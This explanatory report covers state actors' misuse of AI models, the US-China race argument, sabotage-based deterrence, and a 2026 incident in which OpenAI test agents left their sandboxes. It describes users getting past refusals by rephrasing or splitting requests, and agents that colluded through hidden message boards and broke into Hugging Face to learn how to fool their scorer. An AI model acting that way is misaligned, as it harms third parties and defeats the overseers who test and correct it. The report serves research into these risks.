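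Anthropic said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but it didn't publish its reasons, name any victims or release technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would have let other defenders search for the same intruders. Security researchers complained about this at the time. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, said the attackers had invented nothing new. LeCun, who had dismissed Russell's warnings in 2019, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. Anthropic also corrected its first announcement, which had given the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second.

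Beaumont's point is consistent with Anthropic's own account, in which the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. It also does little to weaken the finding, since an attack with old tools and far fewer people would still be a change. The missing evidence is a more serious problem, because outsiders have to take both the 80–90% figure and the attribution to Beijing on trust. There is still little reason to doubt that somebody used Claude to break into several organisations, since few companies would invent such a thing about their own product. Anthropic's 2026 report partly addresses the lack of evidence by including technical indicators for many of its cases.

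### Surveillance and influence work from China

The Chinese cases in the 2026 report mostly involve surveillance. In one, a municipal cyber police unit used Claude to monitor public sentiment, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. In a linked case, Claude refused to produce a report on potential troublemakers, then complied when the user rephrased the request and named ten private citizens for the police to "control". A local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad and turned the procedure into a manual for its staff. The bureau also asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

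The most aggressive operation concerned Uyghurs in Syria, some of whom had joined the new Syrian army. An operator who didn't speak Arabic used Claude to pick out people under financial or family pressure, write to them in Syrian dialect and translate their replies as they arrived. The operator offered them money to report on Uyghur units. Claude refused some requests, including for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic saw the operator hold these conversations but did not say that anyone agreed to spy.

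OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described an apparent surveillance operation, seemingly from China, and a separate effort to produce anti-American articles in Spanish. A year later, OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later notes suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

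Chinese users also used Claude for military work. One drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. Another, whom Anthropic connects to military research institutions, built software for jamming radar and ranking air-defence targets, and partway through changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic's rules forbid this use of Claude, and the company doesn't serve China. Such software would matter in a war, but defence researchers in every large country plan for war, so this planning isn't evidence of an attack.

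Most of the completed harm in these cases fell on Chinese citizens, minorities and exiles. The best-documented victims so far are people Beijing already considered a domestic problem, although British and American officials who warn about Chinese AI talk mainly about their own infrastructure.

### Russian propaganda, spying and malware

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) reported that the operations the company had shut down, some of them Russian, had not gained a significant audience by using its services. Later evidence is mostly consistent with this, except where the propagandists already had an audience.

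A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write daily pro-Russian and anti-French material for a radio station that the Wagner mercenary group had founded in 2017. The operator also used Claude to draw up contracts requiring staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia, and to help decide whom to dismiss. Claude refused to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Anthropic put this Russian operation in Category Four of the Breakout Scale, the highest rating of any influence campaign in its report. Researchers use the scale to describe how far content has spread, from Category One, a single community on a single platform, up to Category Six, the greatest public exposure.

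Russian state media used Claude to edit copy. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used it to turn local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, and spread false claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of September 2025. One Telegram post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views. Sandu's party kept its majority. The articles may have had some effect, but it is unlikely to have been decisive. The radio station and the state outlets reached people through transmitters and readerships they had before they started using a chatbot.

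Espionage produced more tangible results. Anthropic describes a Russian group whose activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly Ukrainian and European government bodies and makers of drone components. It took email from at least eight organisations and copied the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority.

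AI agents also monitored whether antivirus products recognised the group's malware, and rewrote it until the products no longer did. This takes away some of the time defenders normally gain by learning to recognise an attacker's tools. Microsoft had separately reported in July 2026 on the method the group used against hotel guests, so Anthropic isn't the only source for that part of the account.

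In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware that requested commands from a language model during an attack and ran them on the victim's computer. The team attributed it with moderate confidence to the Russian group APT28, also known as Forest Blizzard. The model was Qwen, an open-weight system from the Chinese company Alibaba, which the malware reached through a public hosting service. That November, Google (2025) reported other malware that could rewrite its own code to escape detection, and said 2025 was the first time it had found code that called on AI while running.

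The Ukrainian sample used AI to generate commands for describing the computer and copying documents, tasks that ordinary malware has performed for decades. Generating new commands each time makes them harder to recognise, but unlike a fixed program, the malware stops working if the hosting service cuts it off.

Two other Russian cases involved weapons. In one, a small team used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some code onto circuit boards. Anthropic judged them to be freelancers, not a state body, and could not verify their claim to have received government money. In the other case, a user bought equipment through China and Hong Kong for Russian government and defence customers, and used Claude to draft emails that hid who the buyers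 were.

### Iran and the war of 2026

Iranian groups had moved only a little beyond the phishing emails of 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that the Iranian group APT42 used generative AI to search for official email addresses before approaching people. Such research makes a false message more convincing, but evidence that APT42 did it doesn't show how many recipients were deceived.

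The war between Iran and the United States and Israel increased the workload of Iran's propaganda institutions, and three of them used Claude to plan what they called "soft war" or "cognitive warfare". According to Anthropic, Claude wrote manuals, plans for fictitious personas and messages in six languages, and its users attributed false claims about the war to American research institutions such as RAND and Brookings. One official wrote that cultural attachés should aim "not to be the narrator, but the director" of these stories. Channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards carried some of the material, and Anthropic placed the campaign in Category Three.

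Another Iranian user had Claude compile public information on American warships in the region into handbooks with targeting recommendations. The sources included photo captions, ship and aircraft transponders, and commercial satellite images. Anthropic banned the account and told the authorities, and it reported no attack that relied on the handbooks. This is the Iranian case closest to a government using AI to kill people in another country. It is also the hardest to assess, because a navy at war would collect the same public information anyway.

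As in China, much of the work was domestic. Two linked security units used 16 accounts to build surveillance software, including a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times utility and collected users' identities from social networks. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Claude refused explicit requests for profiles and propaganda but helped with many of the tools. It also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a third user, who then got more help by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking pieces.

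Opponents of Iran's government did similar things. A network that Anthropic links to the exiled opposition group MEK had an AI agent imitate a real activist and hold live conversations with his contacts in Iran, who apparently didn't know it wasn't him. An operation that Anthropic ties with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates ran about 300 fake accounts and wrote testimony to be delivered at the UN Human Rights Council. Of the nine influence operations in the 2026 report, only three came from Russia or Iran, and none came from China or North Korea. Several governments and companies that aren't on the usual list of four adversaries do the same work.

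### North Korea's remote workers and thieves

North Korea's most distinctive use of AI is to get and keep remote jobs at foreign companies. Its citizens apply under false identities and send their pay home, in breach of sanctions. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) reported that such workers had used Claude to invent work histories, pass technical interviews and then do the work, some of it for large American technology companies. Some seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it.

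This may be the clearest case of uplift in the record. The scheme is older than ChatGPT, and the US government warned employers about thousands of these workers in May 2022. But the regime used to need people with years of technical training. If someone without that training can now keep a programmer's job, the number of possible workers is much larger. Nobody has published how many more got hired.

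CyberScoop, reporting on Google's findings of February 2026, describes one North Korean hacking group that used Gemini to research jobs and salaries at security and defence companies. Another consulted it several days a week for technical support, including new malware code when an operation got stuck. According to the article, state groups nearly always treated Gemini as one tool among many.

North Korea does the most financial damage through theft, and AI's part in it is difficult to find. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that North Korean hackers stole $1.7 billion in 2022, almost all of it before ChatGPT was released. Its estimates for later years were about $0.7 billion in 2023, about $1.3 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025. Roughly three quarters of the 2025 total came from a single theft from the exchange Bybit. If AI were the main cause, the totals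 would probably have risen more steadily. Because a few very large thefts determine each year's total, it is impossible to tell from these figures whether AI had a moderate effect.

Anthropic's 2026 report names a country in some of its cases, but none of those cases concerns North Korea. North Korean hackers may have moved to other companies' models or to open-weight ones, or they may have become better at avoiding detection.

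### What would have happened without AI

Anthropic judges uplift by an operation's speed, scale and depth. A proper measurement would compare similar hackers attacking similar targets with and without AI. Nobody can run that experiment on a foreign intelligence service, so the companies infer uplift from their logs. They can see that a job took three hours, but they have to estimate how long it would have taken without AI and whether the attackers would have attempted it at all.

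The attackers would certainly have attempted most of the espionage without AI. Russian foreign intelligence didn't need a language model to get into American government agencies through the software company SolarWinds in 2020, nor did Chinese hackers need one to take the personnel records of about 21 million people from the US government in 2015. Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The NCSC's assessment that hostile actors' goals will stay largely unchanged implies much the same for cyber attacks.

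Without AI, most of these operations would probably still have taken place, but with more staff and fewer targets. The difference in targets could matter a great deal, because a police bureau with ten analysts has to choose which exiles to follow. If AI lets each analyst do the work of ten, the bureau can also follow exiles it would otherwise have ignored. Anthropic says that a Chinese religious-affairs unit that once had many teams of analysts now produces thousands of investigations a month from a single office.

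AI also helps more where it supplies a skill that an operator lacks. The recruiter in the Syrian case could have hired an Arabic speaker, but a secret operation has few to choose from. AI makes a trained Russian hacker faster, but it lets a North Korean who can't program work as a programmer. This suggests that AI helps weaker groups more than strong ones, and the criminal cases support that. Anthropic describes criminals who went from first access to bulk theft within hours, and a lone French-speaking activist who was tracking 42 political and media organisations and got inside at least 14 of them. Governments' enemies and ordinary thieves also get some of the benefits that governments get from AI.

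The trend since 2024 is upward. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that hostile groups achieved productivity gains in research, deception and malware development in the final quarter of 2025. In March Microsoft called AI "tradecraft", the term for a spy's ordinary working methods. The May edition of Google's tracker described a shift towards "industrial-scale" use. It draws partly on Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which investigates break-ins from the victim's side and can therefore find attacks that used models other than Google's. These companies also sell security services, so they benefit commercially from a growing threat. But their accounts have changed in the same direction as the models' abilities, and in 2024 two of them said that the gains were small.

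Past results may also understate future ones. Apart from one case of a rival copying its model, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, which have stricter safeguards. The governments in these cases used older or weaker versions, and models they could run themselves.

American and British intelligence agencies have evidence that the companies lack, such as intercepted communications, but their public statements in 2026 focus more on these states' hostility than on how much AI has helped them. Neither Gabbard nor the NCSC gives a number for how much damage AI added. Gabbard and Horne both rank China first. The companies' records, though limited, are consistent with that ranking, since the Chinese cases are the most varied and the North Korean ones the narrowest.

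Nothing in this record resembles the biological attack that Schmidt feared, although some of it is troubling. Anthropic described five cases in which scientists in countries it does not serve used Claude for research on dangerous viruses or toxins. Several of the cases involved state-supported programmes. Anthropic withheld the countries' names and did not claim that the scientists meant harm, and the same research could lead to vaccines and painkillers. In one case, on bird flu, its safeguards had limited the researcher to its weakest models, and it judged the help to be mainly clerical. A separate search of 30 days of activity from hostile states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concluded that these states' scientists want American models and will get around controls to use them, but that the cases were not evidence of an imminent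 biological threat.

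## The contest with China as an argument against slowing down, 2025 to mid-2026

As far as investigators can tell, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have mostly worked with AI models that were not the best of their time. What such a government might do with a better model than anyone else's is a further worry, and from 2025 American politicians and AI companies used it as a reason not to slow down. Their argument has four premises:

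1. A rival state is close behind the United States in AI.
2. If it took the lead, it would use it to dominate other countries.
3. Slowing down would hand it the lead.
4. Its domination would be worse than the extra risk of losing control of AI that comes with going fast.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the argument in much the same way in *Against racing to AGI*. Their version concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. The second premise relies on what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that people usually debate whether there is a race without examining the other assumptions. The rival is nearly always China. Amodei observes that North Korea has no significant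 AI industry.

### Who has used the argument

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He warned other governments that authoritarian partners could get into their information infrastructure, and that excessive regulation could kill a young industry. He didn't estimate the risk of losing control of AI, so he didn't make the comparison that the fourth premise requires.

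The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, had "Winning the Race" in its title. It called for faster permits for data centres and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. It also proposed research into understanding and controlling AI systems, partly because armed forces can't rely on unpredictable ones. NSCAI had recommended testing for much the same reason in 2021.

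Others cited the race with China to oppose rules that had little to do with catastrophe. OpenAI told the White House that restrictions on training with copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. Advertisements for a federal moratorium on state AI laws warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to Lawfare. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the same message in industry white papers and congressional hearings. These companies stood to gain from lighter regulation, which is a reason to check their premises but doesn't make those premises false.

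Anthropic's use of the argument is the most revealing, because the company was founded to make AI safer. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that under the revised policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That competitor could be OpenAI or Google and need not be Chinese or hostile, so the argument then rests only on the premise that stopping alone achieves nothing. If several evenly matched companies adopt the same condition, none of them ever has to stop.

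### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the leading American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch measures the lag as the time between an American model first reaching a given score across a range of tests and a Chinese model first matching it.

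Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that open-weight models were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, though the figure does not directly compare China with the United States. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the 2026 gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, and notes that the gap narrowed while Washington was tightening its chip controls.

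The first premise is therefore true on any of these estimates. But the estimates measure how quickly a follower catches up with the leader's last model, which is easier than taking the lead. A follower can train on the answers of the leader's model, as Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot of doing. It may also be able to steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach level two or three, while stopping a well-resourced state would take level five. A country that stays seven months behind by copying can't use the same method to get ahead.

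China would probably need far more computing power to overtake the United States. Amodei says China is several years behind in its ability to mass-produce the best chips, which is much longer than the lag between the two countries' models. He wants the United States to sell China no advanced chips, chipmaking tools or data centres.

In December 2025, however, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls. Supporters say such sales keep the world dependent on American technology. Amodei compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

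These sales are hard to reconcile with the race argument. A government that considers a Chinese lead intolerable has more reason to withhold chips than to reject safety rules, since China is short of chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe people who oppose safety tests because testing might let China win, but who also oppose controls on chip sales to China. The paper judges this position neither credible nor coherent.

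### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned in 2018 against describing AI as a race, argued in 2025 that China was not in the race Americans imagined. He wrote in The Wire China that it "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts the country's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He found no support for a Chinese race to AGI in public statements or in the available evidence about investment and the concentration of resources.

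Beijing's policy since then has mostly fitted this description. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aimed to spread AI devices and agents through the economy, with adoption above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to other signs that states were not in an all-out race for a decisive weapon. Governments were putting relatively little money into frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were publishing many of their best models.

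There are good replies to this. China isn't a single actor, and the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot have said they want to build AGI even if officials care more about factories. A secret programme might leave little public evidence. A country that spreads AI through its economy is also acquiring the engineers, data centres and power supply it would need to race later. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is strong against the claim that China was already racing to AGI in 2025, but weaker against the claim that it could start.

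Chinese officials have also warned about losing control of AI, the risk that Americans are urged to accept in order to stay ahead of China. In September 2024 a national standards committee warned in its AI Safety Governance Framework that systems could acquire outside resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. This was much clearer than the State Council's 2017 reference to "robot alienation". The second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and described the danger as a threat to human survival. The framework is non-binding guidance, and Chinese developers have generally published less than leading American companies about tests for such behaviour.

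Still, a government that fears losing control of AI has its own reason to be careful. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. NSCAI had recommended seeking such a declaration. Neither government can verify that the other is complying, but the agreement shows that they can publicly accept at least one limit on military AI.

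### What a lead would be worth

Even if China raced and won, it might not be able to dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that AI advances through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might need an opponent stuck at level 15 to overpower it, though people who fear a decisive advantage seem to imagine that it could overpower one at level 29. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, and factories still have to build the drones, however brilliant the design. Asia Society points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

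The usual answer is that AI will speed up its own development. Hendrycks and colleagues describe 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working around the clock. If they worked ten times faster, they would make a decade's progress in a year. A seven-month lead would then equal nearly six years of progress at the old pace, at least until the follower's own AI researchers caught up. Amodei fears this kind of runaway advantage and wants to make sure no authoritarian country gains one first.

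This answer weakens another part of the argument. People are least able to check AI systems when those systems are rapidly designing their successors, so the process that could produce a decisive lead also makes loss of control more likely. A country can't dominate its rivals with a system it doesn't control. Hendrycks and colleagues think that starting such a process at full speed would make loss of control highly likely, even with the best existing safeguards.

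Whether China would try to dominate others is a separate question. Amodei emphasises that its government is autocratic and runs a high-tech surveillance state, but he also says that Chinese people are the most likely victims of its AI. Autocratic rule at home makes aggression abroad easier to organise, but it doesn't prove an intention to rule the world. The pressure on exiles and the targeting software for Taiwan described earlier show that Beijing's ambitions extend beyond what it now controls, though they fall far short of world domination.

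A defender of the race argument could appeal to gradual economic and military advantage instead of domination. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* reports that many officials and investors think in terms of gradual advantage and see it as a further reason to race. But gradual advantage is a much smaller prize than domination, so risking human extinction for it is harder to justify.

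### Whether slowing down hands over the lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the third premise as a game between two countries, each of which can race or hold back. The table gives one country's payoffs under the race advocates' assumptions and after each of two revisions.

| Version | Both hold back | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race advocates' assumptions | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
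| Racing brings more catastrophic risk | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A decisive lead is also less likely | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, although both countries would be better off if neither raced. In the last row, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so their revised payoffs alone don't defeat the race argument.

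Their case depends on a country's ability to influence its rival. Let *p* be the chance that the rival races if this country does, and *q* the chance that it races if this country holds back. With the last row's payoffs, racing is worth 3 − 2*p* on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3*q*, so holding back is better if *q* is less than two thirds of *p*. If the rival is certain to race when this country does, holding back is better as long as it lowers that chance to below 67%, or to below 33% with the race advocates' own payoffs.

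The payoffs only rank the outcomes, so these thresholds are illustrations. They do show why the two sides fail to address each other's arguments. Advocates of racing usually say China will race whatever America does, which would make *p* and *q* equal and restraint pointless. Their critics say an American sprint would persuade Beijing that it had to sprint too. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence supports the critics, because if China isn't racing yet, American policy can still affect whether it starts.

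A country could try to lower *q* by offering an agreement with inspections to detect cheating and penalties to deter it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest joint work on safety techniques, mandatory testing and economic sanctions for violators, though they admit concrete proposals for enforcement are scarce. They decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Amodei thinks authoritarian countries would keep developing AI if the democracies stopped, and he sees no means of enforcement that could change their minds. On the present evidence he is right that no such means exists, but governments have hardly tried to build one.

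### How Amodei weighs autocracy against misalignment

The fourth premise depends on a comparison between two catastrophes. Suppose racing cuts the chance of a hostile state dominating the world from 10% to 5%, but raises the chance of permanent loss of control from 5% to 8%. Racing is then worth it if the two outcomes are equally bad, but a mistake if loss of control is twice as bad, perhaps because it could end in extinction. Nobody knows the real numbers, and modest differences in them change the answer.

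Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, is among the fullest attempts to consider both catastrophes. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought its remedies more worth reading than its warnings.

Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in about 2027. A national security adviser would first ask whether this "country of geniuses" had hostile aims of its own. If it simply followed instructions, the adviser would worry about terrorists hiring some of its people, or a dictator owning all of them.

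His example of an AI that exterminates humanity over its treatment of animals belongs to the first worry. He lists it with a model that thinks it is in a video game and must defeat every other player, and with models that develop paranoid or violent personalities. He argues that an intelligent, persistent and hard-to-control system could turn destructive in ways nobody predicted. He thinks misalignment has a "measurable probability", but he doesn't give a number.

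He writes in more detail about autocracy, arguing that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some refuse. AI could remove that limit by running drone swarms, reading everyone's communications, producing personalised propaganda and advising on strategy. Nuclear weapons might not deter a state with such tools, because it might find its rivals' submarines, or win through surveillance and propaganda without a clear moment of attack. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat of this kind. Democracies with advanced AI come second, ahead of other non-democratic countries with large data centres and of AI companies, including his own.

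Amodei says he is probably substantially more worried about the use of AI to seize power than about its use by individuals and small groups for destruction. He doesn't say whether autocracy or misalignment worries him more, but he asks for firmer action against autocracy. To deal with misalignment, he would start with laws that make companies disclose their tests and risks, and would wait for stronger evidence before imposing stricter rules. Against the Chinese government, he would cut off chips now and arm democracies with AI, although the decisive Chinese advantage he fears is as hypothetical as a rogue superintelligence. This difference is partly defensible, because chip controls burden American developers less than restrictions on their own models would.

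He acknowledges that taking time to make AI safe is "in genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead of autocracies. He calls stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He proposes slowing the autocracies instead. If autocracies can't get chips, democracies gain a buffer of a few years and can use some of it to build powerful AI more carefully.

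This is the strongest part of the essay, because it treats a lead as something to use for safety. But the argument works only if the leading companies use their lead that way. An American lead over China doesn't stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from racing each other, so Amodei also calls for a common legal framework within democracies. The argument also requires that denying China chips doesn't make Beijing more determined to race. Amodei doesn't discuss the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look to another like preparations for attack.

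His company has an interest in these conclusions, since they allow it to keep building frontier models and supplying American defence and intelligence agencies. Yet he argued against chip sales that his government approved, and by September 2026 he was calling for the industry to slow down.

### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, uses the contest between states as a reason for restraint. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Schmidt, the former NSCAI chair, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Wang had championed the race with China. The paper treats rival states, terrorists and loss of control as three threats to national security that governments have to manage together.

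Hendrycks and colleagues describe the threats from AI itself and from hostile states as overlapping. An escaped AI could steal cryptocurrency, as North Korea does, to pay for its own computing. A state that fears falling behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI, as some people in the Cold War preferred nuclear war to communism. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who decided before the first atomic test that the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere was three in a million. A 10% risk would be more than 30,000 times his limit.

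"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities that would trigger it, and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. It also rejects an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission on China had recommended in 2024. Beijing would be equally threatened if the project succeeded or if the Americans lost control of what they had built, so it would have a strong reason to stop the project before it finished.

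Their alternative is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project. A rival would start by spying. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or the model, or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the site. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default, because data centres are large, visible and hard to defend.

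To maintain the deterrent, states should tell each other which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary chatbot service by mistake. AI inspectors might one day confirm that a site is following the rules without revealing its secrets. Terrorists and small pariah states are less predictable, so the strategy relies on keeping chips and dangerous models away from them. It therefore treats China as a rival to deter, while its approach to North Korea is closer to denying it the technology.

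This plan has an advantage over the ordinary race argument because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other or agree on which threat is worse. A government that fears Chinese domination and one that fears losing control of an AI would both object to the same project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate that delays superintelligence and gives both sides a reason to negotiate inspections.

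The plan also needs conditions that may not all hold for long. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists clear red lines that rivals can monitor, and the ability and will to sabotage a project. Security has to be strong enough to stop thieves from taking a model but weak enough to let rival governments see it and break in. A company that improved its defences against criminals might unintentionally weaken the deterrent.

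Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves further study but could at best delay advanced AI. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers train dangerous systems without one enormous data centre, which leaves saboteurs without an obvious target. If AI makes computer systems much harder to break into, covert sabotage will stop working, leaving only missile strikes. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed a decisive system was inside. Rivals might also train their AI systems to be aggressive towards each other, which could encourage the power-seeking that deterrence was meant to prevent.

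In Perry World House's September 2025 collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues instead that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. The comparison with mutual assured destruction doesn't settle the matter, because mutual assured destruction came to rest on weapons that each side had tested and could roughly count, while governments would have to recognise a dangerous AI project under MAIM before anyone has seen what it can do.

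## AI agents acting outside their instructions, June to November 2026

The dispute over deterrence concerned AI projects more dangerous than any that yet existed, but by the summer of 2026 there were smaller cases to study. Companies had begun to disclose that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers without being told to. A year earlier, Anthropic had said it knew of no agentic misalignment in real use. The reported damage was modest. In the largest case, the developer had kept what its agents wrote before they acted, so outsiders could look for motives, which they can rarely do with a foreign intelligence service.

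### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes a break-in that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It did not know whose agents were responsible until OpenAI came forward.

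OpenAI's agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses such tests to measure how dangerous a model is before release, and runs them in sandboxes, which are virtual computers isolated from everything else. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

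OpenAI admitted investigators from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, another safety research group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

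The incident began on 8 July, when an agent that was stuck on its task left a request for help where other agents could see it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting messages there. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them. The next day, agents found ways into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to help. Of 533 agents that had already been using the message board for some hours, more than 90% joined in. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

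In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials, and one agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Agents then attacked OpenAI's own research network and by 19 July had administrator control of a cluster of its machines. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and used material that the earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

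OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists failures to act on evidence that models were leaving their test environments. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, when an OpenAI team saw some of this activity. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. They advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' traffic knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

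### What the agents were trying to get

Many ExploitGym tasks had no solution, which the test's developers had not intended. They estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had a way to work out the correct flag for any task without attacking anything.

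But the agents had read the research paper that describes the test and concluded that the scoring program would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. So they set out to fool the scorer, hoping that Hugging Face held records that would reveal how it worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

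Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
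| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason was to understand or reach the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and to find solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The disagreement is minor, because both are ways of cheating on a test and the investigators found them hard to separate. Neither these motives nor the causes OpenAI gives include hostility to humans or concern for the planet.

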